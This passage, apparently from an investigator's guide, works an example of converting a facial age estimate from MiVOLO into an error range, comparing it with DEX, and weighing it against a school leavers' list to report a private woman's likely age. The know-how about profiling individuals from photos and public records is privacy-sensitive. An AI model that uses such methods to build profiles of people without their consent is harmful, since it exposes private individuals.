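Suppose MiVOLO returns "female, 31" for a profile picture that a woman posted in December 2021. An investigator who copied "female, 31" into a report in December 2026 would be presenting a guess about an old photo as a fact about her today.

The investigator can first turn the estimate into a range. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, about 80 percent of them are smaller than 1.6 times its MAE. MiVOLO's MAE in Ren and colleagues' comparison was 5.1 years, so

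range = 31 ± 1.6 × 5.1 = 31 ± 8, or about 23 to 39

DEX had an error of 7.8 years on photos of non-celebrities, which would give a range of about 19 to 43. Both ranges are approximate, because the model may be more or less accurate on this kind of picture.

The woman's biography uses "she", which is a better source than the gender classifier. Her old school's website also lists her among the pupils who left in 2008. If she was 18 then, she was born in about 1990. The entry could read:

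> Her biography uses "she". In a profile picture posted in December 2021, she appears to be about 23 to 39. MiVOLO estimated her age as 31, and its average error in tests is 5 years. The picture may be older than the post. Her school lists her as a 2008 leaver, which suggests she is now about 36. Her date of birth is unconfirmed.

The school's list is independent evidence because it does not come from the photo. A second age estimate from the same photo would not be independent, since the same lighting or filter could mislead both estimators. It can still help if the first estimate came from a VLM, because a large gap between the two estimates may mean that the VLM mistook the woman for someone famous.

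In this case, the school record narrows her age far more than the photo does. The investigator can leave the facial age estimate out of the report and delete it, unless they need it to check whether the picture shows her.
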